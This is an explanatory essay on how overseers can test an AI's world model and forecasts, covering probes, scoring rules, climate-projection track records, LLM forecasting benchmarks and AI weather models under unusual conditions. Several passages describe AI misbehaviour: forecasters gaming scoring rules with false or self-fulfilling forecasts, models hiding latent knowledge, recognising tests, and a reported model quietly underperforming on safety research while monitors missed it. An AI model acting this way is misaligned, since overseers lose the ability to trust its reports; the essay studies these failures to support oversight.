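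To create detours, the researchers sometimes replaced the network's chosen turn with another legal one. (These are the "blocked streets" in Quanta Magazine's account.) The shortest routes in this data average a little under 40 turns, so replacing 1% of turns puts a detour in roughly a third of journeys. About a third of routes failed, which suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make a route fail.

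The researchers also drew the map implied by the directions of the network trained on random routes. It contained streets at impossible angles and flyovers that don't exist. Occasional slips on a good map don't explain this, because adding errors to correct directions at the same rate produced a map much closer to the real one. Yet even when detours overrode half the turns, 97% of the network's routes were valid. An overseer could therefore have used it to find a robust route, but not to plan a new one-way system.

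Legal moves are weak evidence because most positions don't test whether the network represents the board accurately. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game like Connect Four, with seven columns and 1,000 rows, that continues until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full. A world model can likewise make correct routine predictions for years without capturing how the world works.

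A probe has a different weakness, which is that the network may not use the information the probe finds in its activations. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues therefore test how a network applies what it has learned to new tasks. Their "inductive bias probe" trains the network further on a small data set in which the answers depend only on the true state of the world, then tests its answers on other inputs. Across many such data sets, a network that organises its inputs by the true state should give matching answers for inputs in the same state and usually different answers for inputs in different states.

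They applied this to a network with 109 million parameters that had learned to predict the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions explained over 99.99% of the variation in position. Under Newton's laws, the next position follows from the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. But when the researchers trained the network further on 100 small data sets built from these quantities, the network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

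They then trained it to predict the force on each planet, and used a formula-searching program to find the law its predictions followed. Five samples of solar systems gave five different laws. None was Newton's, and in three of them the force didn't depend on distance. A comparison model given the true state recovered the right law every time.

The Othello results were similar. On the test of whether a network gives the same answers for identical boards, a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) scored 0.703 after training on 20 million games and 0.708 with no such training. The trained networks seemed to group boards by their legal next moves, which was all their training had required.

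In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) investigated why the original network failed with orbits. It had received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, so it had to learn which ones were neighbours, and it had only partly done so. Liu's group supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise to the past positions during training so that small errors would not compound. What the network learned depended on how many past positions it was given. With 100, probes could read the dimensions of the planet's ellipse from its activations almost perfectly, and the force less well; with only two, the reverse was true.

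The network that fitted ellipses also predicted more accurately over long periods, so an overseer who compared the two networks' forecasts would pick the one without the force law. That choice is fine for predicting an undisturbed planet, but it could be wrong for a plan to push an asteroid off course, because the push changes the ellipse but not the law of gravity. Liu and colleagues expect the force-based network to do better in unfamiliar conditions, though they call this speculation. Their evidence also comes from ordinary probes, which may detect a force that the network doesn't use. And they could look for forces only because they already knew the physics, whereas nobody has a list of the right quantities to look for in a model of an economy.

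If researchers could read the whole world model at once, they wouldn't need such a list. The forum essay *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* argues that this is realistic for advanced AI, because many parts of the system have to use the same knowledge and so need it in a consistent format. The essay concedes that the evidence from existing language models is mixed. In one experiment, researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Its answers to questions about the tower reflected the edit, but its answers to questions about Rome didn't mention the tower. If knowledge is scattered like this, an overseer may find one copy of a prediction while the plan relies on another.

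### Asking the AI

Asking is the cheapest method, and with a language model it is the obvious one. The overseer can check the answers against each other before anything has happened. Suppose the reservoir operator asks the AI about the storm in four separate sessions, so that it can't fit each answer to the others. It gives a 40% chance of heavy rain. It puts the chance of an overflow at 25% if the rain is heavy and 5% if it isn't. Asked directly for the overall chance of an overflow, it says 8%. But the other answers imply

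0.4 × 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.13

The release is worth its cost at probabilities above 10%, so the AI's answers support both plans. Someone who could bet against the AI at all these odds would win £5 on every £100 ticket, whatever the weather. The wording of a question can matter too. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which language models made inconsistent predictions about a molecule when researchers described it in different ways.

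Consistency checks don't need outcomes, which makes them useful for plans that nobody has tried. But they catch only some errors. If the AI had answered 13% to the direct question, all its answers would agree, and the true chance could still be 3%. A developer can also train an AI to be consistent without making its forecasts more accurate.

Once outcomes are known, the overseer can give the AI an incentive to be honest. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters expect their best score when they state the probability they believe. One such rule charges a penalty equal to the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes *p* and states *q* expects a penalty of

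p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term is the same whatever the forecaster says, and the first is zero only for an honest answer. Under many reasonable-looking rules, an honest answer doesn't get the lowest expected penalty. If the penalty is the unsquared gap, a forecaster who believes 12% expects a penalty of 0.21 for answering 12% and 0.12 for answering zero.

But the honesty argument assumes that the forecast doesn't affect what happens, and forecasts about plans usually do. Suppose plan A has a 50% chance of success and plan B has 5%. An honest forecaster expects a penalty of 0.25 on plan A and about 0.05 on plan B, because a likely failure is easier to predict than a coin toss. If the operator carries out the plan with the higher predicted chance of success, and only that plan's forecast is scored, an AI that minimizes its expected penalty will say that plan A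 has no chance. The operator then chooses plan B, and nobody finds out that the forecast for plan A was false.

A forecast can also make itself true. Suppose a public warning of a bank run would cause one 98% of the time, while a calm forecast would leave the chance at 10%. Forecasts of 98% and 10% would both be accurate, but the expected penalty is 0.02 for the first and 0.09 for the second, so the AI scores better by predicting the run. The reservoir has the opposite problem, because no forecast can be accurate. If the operator releases water whenever the forecast reaches 10%, any forecast of 10% or more prevents the overflow, and any lower forecast leaves the chance at 12%.

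The operator can avoid this by asking for the chance of an overflow *if the usual schedule stays in place*. That figure doesn't depend on what the operator does after reading it. The bank's case is harder because the depositors can read the forecast too. Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke suggested in 2017 scoring an AI only on occasions when nobody saw its answer, which removes the reward for influencing people.

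Even when the incentives are right, the AI may report different predictions from the ones its plan is based on. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021). In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. A thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera so that it still shows the diamond in place. The AI's internal predictions may include the theft, but its answers may not.

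If people trained an AI by rewarding answers that looked right to them, it may have learned to report what it knows, or it may have learned to report what a person would believe from the evidence they can see. Both habits give the same answers in every case that people judged correctly, so rewarding those answers doesn't favor either habit. The answers differ when the AI knows something that its overseers can't see, and a plan too complicated for people to check is likely to involve such knowledge.

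Overseers can at least compare an AI's stated predictions with its plans. If it says that a spillway gate jams once in 100 attempts, but its plans always avoid the gate at great expense, the plans probably rest on a different number. The operator could also tell the AI that an inspection has raised the estimated chance of a jam to one in five. If a plan that relies on the gate doesn't change, the stated prediction may have had little to do with the plan. These checks can expose a mismatch but can't rule one out, which is one reason some researchers want planners to use only an explicit model that people can inspect.

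### When the AI recognises a test

An AI may recognise a test and behave differently or withhold effort, whereas a climate model computes the same thing whoever runs it and for whatever reason. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without saying so, and that its monitors had mostly missed this. AI models sometimes say that they are being tested, and the UK AI Security Institute reported in October 2026 that newer Anthropic models did so more often.

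This weakens all three methods. A robot that holds back on the button questions breaks the assumption that lets an overseer infer its predictions. An AI can give consistent answers that differ from the predictions it would act on. Probes depend less on the AI's cooperation, but researchers have to fit them to activations from particular sessions. If the AI treats those sessions as tests, the probes may not work in real use.

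Overseers can make tests harder to recognise by collecting predictions during ordinary work. The reservoir operator could record the AI's forecast of the water level every morning for a year, without telling it which forecasts anyone will check. This works only for things the AI predicts routinely, so a question about flooding a valley for the first time would still stand out.

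## Testing predictions on outcomes the model has not seen

Once the overseer has the AI's predictions in writing, the next step is to compare them with what happens. An accurate "prediction" of a past period, which modellers call a hindcast, is weaker evidence than it seems, although it is easy to check because the outcomes are already on record.

### Why a good hindcast is weak evidence

Suppose a developer tests twenty versions of a flood model on records of ten past storms, and each version in effect tosses its own coin to predict whether a storm will make the reservoir overflow. Each version has about a 5% chance of getting at least eight storms right, but there is about a 68% chance that at least one of the twenty will. If the developer keeps that version and reports its record, the reservoir operator sees a model that was right about eight storms out of ten, though it will get only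 about five of the next ten right.

Tuning can make a model look more accurate on past data than it will be on new data, even when nobody means to mislead. Climate models contain parameters for processes too small for their grids, such as cloud formation. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020) warn that hindcasts are not always independent of how modellers tuned those parameters. Learned world models are a more extreme case, because training adjusts millions or billions of parameters until the output fits past data.

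A bad hindcast is more informative than a good one. If a model can't reproduce a period its makers could see while tuning it, there is little reason to expect it to do better on a period they have never seen.

### Setting up a clean test

The safest outcomes to test on are those that haven't happened yet. Even then, an overseer has to make several decisions before the first result comes in.

The developer has to keep the model unchanged throughout the test. For a language model, this includes its standing instructions and search tools, because changing either can change the forecasts. Metaculus, a forecasting platform that runs tournaments for AI forecasting programs ("bots"), let outside developers update their bots during its spring 2026 season. This is reasonable in a competition, but the scores then reflect the developers' updates as well as the bots' own abilities. Metaculus kept its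 own comparison bots unchanged all season.

The overseer also has to register the predictions, with dates, where nobody can alter or quietly drop them. Each one must be specific enough for a stranger to check, such as a 12% chance that water passes over the spillway before 1 March if the usual schedule stays in place. A prediction like "the reservoir should cope" is too vague to score.

The next step is to compare the model with a simple baseline. If one in ten past storms caused an overflow, the baseline might always predict a 10% chance of one. Without this comparison, a model that never predicts an overflow would look impressive because it would be right for about 90% of storms.

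Last, the overseer has to fix the score, since someone who tries several scores afterwards can usually find one that flatters the model. For yes-or-no events the usual choice is the Brier score, which is the squared penalty from the discussion of honest forecasting:

Brier score = (p − y)²

Here *p* is the stated probability and *y* is the outcome, 1 or 0. A lower score is better, and testers average scores over many questions because one outcome gives very little evidence of who forecasts well. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) gives an example from Iowa. Before the election, the firm's forecasters gave the Democrat a 52% chance, while the betting market Polymarket gave 43%. The Democrat won, so the forecasters scored (0.52 − 1)² = 0.23 and the market scored 0.32. If the Democrat had lost, the scores would have been 0.27 and 0.18, and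 the market would have looked better.

For quantities such as a water level, the counterpart is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). Let *F(x)* be the forecast probability that the level will be at most *x*, and let *y* be the level that occurs. Then

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[y ≤ x])² dx

where the bracket is 1 if the level turned out to be at most *x* and 0 if it didn't. In other words, it takes the Brier score for the question "will the level be at most *x*?" and adds it up over every possible *x*. Suppose the AI gives equal chances to a peak of exactly 20 metres and one of exactly 22, and the peak is 21. Between 20 and 22 metres the forecast probability is one half, so it misses by one half throughout. The score is 0.5² × 2 = 0.5 metres. A forecast that was certain of 20 metres would have scored 1 metre, because for a single number the CRPS is just the size of the error.

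A skill score is 1 minus the ratio of the model's average score to the baseline's. It is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions as good as the baseline's, and negative for worse ones.

Average scores can mislead when the events that matter are rare. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical set of 50 questions about coin tosses and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the coin tosses gets an average Brier score of about 0.125, where lower is better. Another forecaster, who has no special knowledge of the rare events but does somewhat better on the coin tosses, gets about 0.10. An overseer worried about a dam failure would want the first forecaster, and so should score the dangerous events separately.

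Calibration by itself isn't enough either. In another of their examples, a forecaster gives each of 100 cardinals a 1% chance of becoming pope, which is perfectly calibrated but useless. A second forecaster gives five front-runners 10% each and everyone else about 0.5%, and one of the front-runners wins. This forecast is less well calibrated but much more informative. In this case, the Brier score correctly favors the second forecaster, at about 0.0085 against 0.0099 (lower is better).

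### Fifty years of climate projections

Some climate predictions are now old enough to check against what happened. Hausfather and colleagues collected projections of global average surface temperature from models published between 1970 and 2007. They excluded the 2007 projection from the main count because ten years of data were too few to judge it, leaving 17 projections from 1970 to 2001. They compared each with the temperatures measured from its publication until 2017, or until the projection ended. They counted a projection as consistent with observations if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the projected and observed trends included zero.

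By this standard, 10 of the 17 were consistent with what happened. Four had projected too much warming and three too little.

But a projection combines a guess about what people will emit with a model of how the climate responds, and only the response is the climate model's job. To separate the two, Hausfather and colleagues used the *forcing*, which is the change in the Earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other influences, in watts per square metre. From it they calculated an "implied transient climate response":

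TCR_implied = F₂ₓ × ΔT / ΔF_anthro

Here *ΔT* is the change in temperature, *ΔF_anthro* is the change in forcing due to human activity, and *F₂ₓ* is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide, taken to be 3.7. Suppose a model projects 0.3°C of warming per decade on the assumption that forcing grows by 0.6, and the world then warms by 0.2°C while forcing grows by 0.4. The projected warming is 50% more than the actual warming. But the implied response is 3.7 × 0.5 = 1.85°C in both cases, so the model represented the climate's response to forcing correctly and projected too much warming because the assumed growth in forcing was too high.

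On this measure, 14 of the 17 were consistent with observations. The eight projections that failed at least one of the comparisons were these:

| Projection | Warming over time | Response to forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Mitchell, 1970 | Consistent | Too strong |
| Rasool and Schneider, 1971 | Too little | Too weak |
| Nordhaus, 1977 | Too much | Consistent |
| Schneider and Thompson, 1981 | Too much | Consistent |
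| Hansen and others, 1981, scenario 2a | Too little | Consistent |
| Hansen and others, 1988, scenario A | Too much | Consistent |
| Hansen and others, 1988, scenario B | Too much | Consistent |
| Hansen and others, 1988, scenario C | Too little | Too strong |

Critics often cite Scenario B of 1988, which featured in testimony to the US Congress. It overestimated the warming by about 54%. Its forcing also grew 27% faster than the best estimate of what happened, mostly because it assumed too much methane and too many halocarbons (a group of industrial gases). Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 suggests that the excess forcing explains about half of the excess warming, and that the model's temperature response to forcing was perhaps a fifth too strong, which is within the uncertainty.

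Mitchell's projection is more troubling for anyone who validates models by their results. Its skill score for warming was 0.91, the second highest, but its score for the response was only 0.41. Several models of the 1970s assumed that the atmosphere adjusts to forcing at once, ignoring the delay while the oceans take up heat, so they overestimated the response. They also left out every influence except carbon dioxide, so they underestimated the forcing. These errors offset each other, as in the traffic model whose wrong inflow and wrong capacity gave the right queue. A government that had used such a model to estimate the effect of cutting emissions would have been relying on the overestimated response.

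A planner's predictions are conditional in the same way. The AI predicts what will happen if the operator releases a fifth of the water, given a rain forecast. If the reservoir ends up a metre lower than predicted, the release may have had an unexpected effect, or less rain may have fallen than forecast. The operator can find out by running the frozen model again with the rain that fell. This is a test only if the operator listed the outside inputs, such as rain, beforehand, since otherwise almost any failure can be blamed on one. A bad rain forecast can still ruin the plan, even though it isn't evidence against the model of the reservoir.

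The climate result is good evidence, though not quite as good as "14 out of 17" sounds. Three of the projections came from one model, and all 17 were tested against the same warming trend, so they aren't independent. A projection with a wide confidence interval is also easier to count as consistent. The average skill score was 0.69 on both measures, but the baseline assumed no temperature change, which was easy to beat in a period of steady warming (though this was less obvious in 1970, when many people thought the world had been cooling). Hausfather and colleagues had a sound physical reason for the second measure, but they chose it when the temperatures were already known, and a clean test would have specified it in advance. The measure also fails in cases like Scenario C, which held forcing roughly constant after 2000, because a simple ratio doesn't describe a climate still responding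 to earlier forcing.

### Right on average, wrong in places

Most plans depend on something more local than global average temperature. In *Confronting Earth System Model trends with observations*, Simpson, Shaw and colleagues (2025) reviewed how well modern climate models reproduce a much wider range of observed trends. The models ran through the historical period with forcings based on observations, so the results are mostly hindcasts. Of the 27 trends in their summary, they count ten as successes, seven as partial successes where models get the direction right but not the size, six as failures, and four as too uncertain to call.

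Climate models' successful predictions include global average temperature, the total moisture in the atmosphere, the warming of the Arctic and the growing risk of marine heatwaves. Their clearest failure is in the tropical Pacific, where the west has warmed relative to the east over recent decades, while most models simulate the opposite. Out of 495 simulations, only one had a trend as large as the average observational estimate, and only 20 had one as large as the lowest estimate. The Southern Ocean has also cooled slightly since 1979, while models simulate warming, and the air near the ground in dry regions has not become more humid, although models predicted it would.

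The models also fail to reproduce the strengthening of the North Atlantic winter jet stream since 1951, which has affected rainfall in Europe. Their success with global temperature would therefore give a reservoir operator in western Europe little reason to rely on them when deciding how much water to hold back for the winter.

Accurate global predictions don't guarantee accurate regional ones, partly because regional errors can cancel out in the average. If a model predicts that two regions will each warm by 1°C, and one warms by 2°C while the other doesn't warm at all, the average is exactly right but both regional predictions are wrong. The physics also differs, since the global successes largely involve heat and moisture, while several of the regional failures involve winds and ocean patterns. Natural variation largely averages out over the globe but can dominate a single region for decades,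 so even a perfect model's typical simulation might look quite unlike what actually happened there.

A model's predictions can also match observations for the wrong reasons. In an earlier generation of climate models, the only simulations that matched the observed loss of Arctic sea ice overestimated global warming. An overseer who checked only the ice would have picked those simulations.

Some mismatches, though, come from the measurements or from chance rather than from errors in the model. Researchers once reported that extreme winter cold was increasing in the Northern Hemisphere, contrary to model predictions. The apparent increase came from changes in where measurements were available, and once researchers allowed for this, observations and models agreed that cold extremes had declined. Simpson and colleagues also point out that anyone who checks enough regions and variables will find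 some discrepancies by chance, and that discrepancies are probably easier to publish than successes. So an overseer should decide in advance which predictions to count and which measurements to judge them by.

### Language models as forecasters

The overseer may not know which outcomes a language model has seen. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a survey from August 2026, distinguishes two kinds of leakage.

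A forecasting program can receive information that nobody had on the date of the forecast. The model may also have learned the outcome during training, and cleaning the test data doesn't remove it from the model's parameters. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that telling the model to pretend it is an earlier date doesn't fully solve this second problem.

Developers publish a knowledge cutoff date for a model, but Paleka and colleagues warn against relying on it. They asked a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 when Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping that year, and it reported no meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date in mid-November. This may have been a guess, since in October the press was already discussing a meeting. The model's release date is a safer limit.

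Search engines can also leak later information. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" and restricted the results to pages from before 2020. They still got prominent results about US politics, although the date had no such association until the attack on the Capitol in 2021. Some pages had the wrong date. Others did predate 2020, but the search engine seems to have ranked them by what later became important. Official figures can also change later. Enron drastically restated several years of earnings in 2002, and many databases no longer show the original numbers.

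The choice of questions can give away answers too. In 2021, it would have been reasonable to ask whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to 100. If a tester asks a model that question in 2025 and says the answer is known, the answer has to be no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published test set and at least 10% in another had this kind of flaw. Questions that testers write from old news reports have a different flaw. Nobody would have thought to ask in advance whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, so the question itself strongly suggests that one did.

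Live tests avoid most of this. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, asks only about events that haven't been decided yet. Some questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and software generates others from databases of things like share prices and armed conflicts. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that in 2025 the best model had a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that by July 2026 several AI systems were no longer statistically distinguishable from the superforecasters.

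Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the matter, disputes this in *Not So Fast*. It objects that the human forecasts date from 2024, and that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers, which is not how they normally work. The institute acknowledges that its comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time.

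Good Judgment's other objection seems more serious to me as far as world models go.

ForecastBench shows AI systems the current market price for its market questions, and one earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis (Dominus, 2026), therefore uses the price itself as the baseline. ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters by August 2026. Among those with enough settled market questions, 442 did worse than the price, and none clearly beat it after a correction for the number of forecasters tested. The superforecasters didn't clearly beat it either. Copying a good market is a sensible way to forecast an election, but there is no market on whether a particular reservoir will overflow under an AI's new plan.

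Metaculus runs a cleaner comparison. It hides the human forecasts from the bots, picks the ten best bots on one set of questions, and compares them with ten professional forecasters on another. The score for each yes-or-no question is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio of the bot team's probability for the actual outcome to the professional team's. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots averaged −20.03, meaning they typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a more recent average of −0.26, a gap far too small to distinguish from luck, though four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

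The best AI systems of late 2026 are roughly level with expert human forecasters on questions that resolve within weeks or months. That makes their forecasts useful, but it doesn't show that they can predict what a plan will do. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when researchers tested them about a year earlier, and that better measurements are still to come. A good average score can also hide poor forecasts on a particular subject. Alexander writes that leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem (one of a famous set of open problems in mathematics) by the end of the year.

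### How many tests a rare disaster needs

Suppose a model has passed every test so far. How often might it still fail? If the true failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of passing all *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

After 30 tests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 10%, and after 300 it could be as high as about 1%. To rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the overseer needs about 3,000 tests with no failures, or about 4,700 if one test fails.

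The tests also have to be independent and resemble the situation in the plan. Three thousand daily forecasts of a reservoir's level might include only thirty serious storms, and accuracy on quiet days is almost no evidence of accuracy during a storm. At three serious storms a year, testing the model on 3,000 of them would take a thousand years. Weather services can collect tests much faster because they get new outcomes from around the world every day.

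Even the decision about the early release is hard to settle by counting overflows. It depended on whether the chance of an overflow was above or below 10%, and the AI put it at 12%. The operator would need about 1,000 comparable storms to estimate a rate of 12% to within two percentage points. Scoring the predicted water levels with the CRPS requires fewer storms, because every storm produces a level, whether or not the reservoir overflows. But the operator then has to assume that a model that is accurate at ordinary levels stays accurate near the top of the dam.

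An overseer can also bound the chance of a disaster by breaking it into steps. Suppose that a flood requires an extreme storm to hit the catchment and a spillway gate to jam. If the first has a chance of at most 1 in 10 and the second at most 1 in 100, the flood has a chance of at most 1 in 1,000. About 330 clean tests could support both figures, whereas testing for the flood directly would take about 3,000. (Each bound has 95% confidence, so the overseer can be only about 90% confident that both hold.) But the second figure has to be the chance of a jam *during an extreme storm*. If floating debris jams gates in storms, tests on calm days will give a figure that is far too low, and the estimate for the flood will look more precise than it is.

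Predictions for plans that take decades are harder to test, because a single full test takes as long as the plan. Thirty tests of a thirty-year prediction would take 900 years if run one after another. Thirty reservoirs could be tested at the same time, but one long drought might affect them all, and the tests would then not be independent. The model also goes out of date while the overseer waits. Hausfather and colleagues describe the climate models they tested as operationally obsolete, and AI developers replace their models far faster than climate scientists do. A good record for the old version is only indirect evidence about the new one.

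The overseer can register predictions for the early years, such as how much silt will settle behind a new dam by the second winter, and stop the plan if they turn out to be wrong. This will catch a model that is wrong from the start, but not one that leaves out a slow process, such as a crack that takes twenty years to reach the water.

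## Testing under conditions unlike the training data

A model that is accurate on quiet days can still fail in a storm, so the overseer also needs to know the plan's *support*, which is how well the training data cover the situations and actions in the plan. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a model is used and those in its training data.

### Why important plans leave the data behind

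Important plans tend to involve conditions that the training data barely covers. Disasters are rare, so the records contain few of them. Dam and power grid operators also avoid dangerous states, so their logs contain little data about them. And an AI's plan is often valuable because nobody has tried it. Releasing a fifth of the water, for example, could bring the reservoir to its lowest winter level on record, even if the storm turns out to be ordinary.

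To judge whether the training data covers a situation, an overseer has to check the combination of quantities as well as the past range of each one. In April 2024, about 60 mm of rain fell in 12 hours on the area around Dubai, where the maximum in the training data of several AI weather models was 33 mm. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, found that the southerly wind and the humidity were each within their past range, but their combination was new and carried more moisture north than any in the local record.

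In a model with many variables, on the other hand, some record falls almost every time. Suppose the training data contain 1,000 past situations, each consisting of 1,000 independent numbers. A new situation has a chance of 2 in 1,001 of setting a record high or low for any one number, so the chance that it sets at least one record is

1 − (1 − 2/1001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.86

Real quantities are correlated, which lowers the figure, but an overseer still can't treat every value outside the training range as a warning. The values to worry about are those that the plan's outcome depends on.

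### A withholding test on hurricanes

A withholding test creates unfamiliar conditions by removing a whole class of cases from the training data, retraining the model, and testing it on that class. Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026) point out in *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* that setting aside a random sample doesn't achieve this, because the training and test data can then contain equally extreme cases.

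AI weather forecasting is a good field for testing a model under conditions unlike its training data. The models learn from decades of past weather, their forecasts can be checked against new outcomes every day, and physics-based models, which solve equations for how the atmosphere moves, provide a strong alternative for comparison. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested FourCastNet, a neural network that predicts the world's weather six hours at a time. They trained it on 1979–2015 data from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model.

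They first removed every moment when the air pressure somewhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa), which roughly picks out tropical cyclones of Category 3 and above. They also removed the two time steps before each such moment, losing about a quarter of the data in total. Because a network trained on less data might do worse for that reason alone, they built a control set of the same size by removing random moments without strong storms. Two more sets each left out the strong storms of one ocean basin. On each of the five sets (the full data and these four), they trained five networks from scratch with different random starting values. They then tested the networks on the 20 Category 5 storms of 2018–2023.

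| Removed from training | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
| Random moments without strong storms | About the same |
| Strong tropical storms everywhere | Much too weak, with pressure hardly falling below 980 hPa |
| Strong storms in one basin (western Pacific or North Atlantic) | In that basin, all storms intensify and many reach Category 5, but less accurately than with the full data |

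When the researchers started the network trained without strong storms from an already strong cyclone, it predicted that the cyclone would weaken. For Hurricane Lee, a Category 5 storm in 2023, they ran the five networks from 51 slightly different starting states each. In all 255 forecasts, the storm stayed at about Category 3.

The usual scores did not reveal this failure. The network was as accurate as the others on global weather, tropical weather, weaker cyclones and even the paths of the strong ones. A check against physics would not have exposed it either. In a real hurricane, the pull of the low pressure at the centre balances the forces that push the rotating air outwards. The network's forecasts violated this balance near the centre, but forecasts from the network trained on all the data violated it about as badly.

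A network that had trained on strong Pacific storms but no strong Atlantic ones could still predict strong Atlantic storms to some extent. But the data without strong tropical storms contained many higher-latitude storms with equally low pressure, and these did not help the network predict strong tropical ones. Tropical cyclones get their energy from heat that condensing water releases, whereas the higher-latitude storms get theirs from temperature contrasts between air masses. So the training data seem to support a prediction only if they include events that work the same way, not just events with similar pressure.

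FourCastNet was an early model, and the experiment covered only one kind of event. Sun and colleagues expect newer models to have the same weakness because they learn in much the same way, but they did not test this.

### Record-breaking weather and the choice of score

Few evaluators can afford to retrain the larger weather models, so most look for real events that went beyond past records. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, found the highest and lowest temperature and the strongest wind for each place and calendar month in the ERA5 data for 1979–2017. They then collected the cases in 2020 that broke these records on land: 162,751 for heat, 32,991 for cold and 53,345 for wind. (One heatwave can count thousands of times, because it covers many places and hours.)

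One study compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Across all weather, the AI models were mostly more accurate. For record-breaking events, HRES was more accurate at nearly every lead time, and the AI models predicted too few records. The further a temperature went beyond the old record, the more the AI models underestimated the extreme, as if their predictions had a soft cap. The results for 2018 were similar.

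Part of this pattern would appear even with a perfect model. These AI models give one number for each place and time, and their training pushes that number towards the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose the temperature tomorrow is equally likely to be 36, 38, 40 or 42°C, and the model correctly predicts the average, 39. Days hotter than 39 average 41, so on those days the forecast looks 2 degrees too low. On days hotter than 41, it looks 3 degrees too low. HRES simulates one possible future instead of an average, so it looks better on days chosen because they were extreme. Zhang and colleagues knew about this problem, and HRES still did better when they chose cases by the forecasts instead of the outcomes, and when they took false alarms into account.

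The results also depend on the reference data. Nobody measures the temperature everywhere, so evaluators compare forecasts with reconstructions, which differ from one another. Zhang and colleagues followed the usual practice of judging AI models trained on ERA5 against ERA5, and HRES against the analysis that ECMWF uses to start its own forecasts. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 2020 comparison on a coarser grid, with the same reference for every model. For heat and cold records two days ahead, all three AI models beat HRES when the reference was ERA5, but HRES beat all three when it was the ECMWF analysis. For wind records, HRES had smaller errors with either reference.

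Newer AI models avoid the averaging problem by producing an ensemble, a set of possible futures. Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four of them with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for 2022. They used a version of the CRPS that counts only the part of a forecast beyond the old record, and averaged it over all cases, including those where no record was broken. Two days ahead, the AI ensembles scored 18–34% better for heat and 34–41% better for cold. For wind, three were better and one was worse.

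*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) also found that AI ensembles forecast record heat better than physics-based ones. Between 39% and 45% of heat records were hotter than every run in ECMWF's ensemble, compared with 9–17% for Google's WeatherNext 2. Some of the older AI models also look better under a different score. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) reports that, when every model was given the same statistical correction, GraphCast's and FuXi's forecasts were more informative about extremes than those of HRES in most settings.

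A model can score well on rare events mostly because of cases where the event doesn't occur. Van Velthoven and colleagues compared WeatherNext 2 with a physics-based ensemble at forecasting heat records two days ahead. About 99% of WeatherNext 2's advantage came from cases where no record was set, because it gave less probability to records that never happened. Fewer false alarms are useful, but when records were set, WeatherNext 2 did no better than the ensemble.

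### Hurricanes again, with newer models

In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026), Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues tested newer AI ensembles on 178 tropical cyclones, 125 from 2021–2023 and 53 from 2025. For the 2025 storms, they compared ECMWF's ensemble with an updated version of the AI model GenCast and with FGN, the Google DeepMind model behind WeatherNext 2. They could score locations for only 41 of these storms because the other 12 appeared in too few of the simulated futures. For about 90% of the 41, FGN gave a higher probability than ECMWF's ensemble to the area where the storm was.

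However, FGN and GenCast both tended to underestimate the storms' peak winds, while ECMWF's ensemble was closer. The AI ensembles also had too little spread, so the real wind fell outside the range of their simulations too often. An emergency planner could therefore use FGN to decide which coast to warn, but should be careful about using its wind forecasts to predict which buildings would survive.

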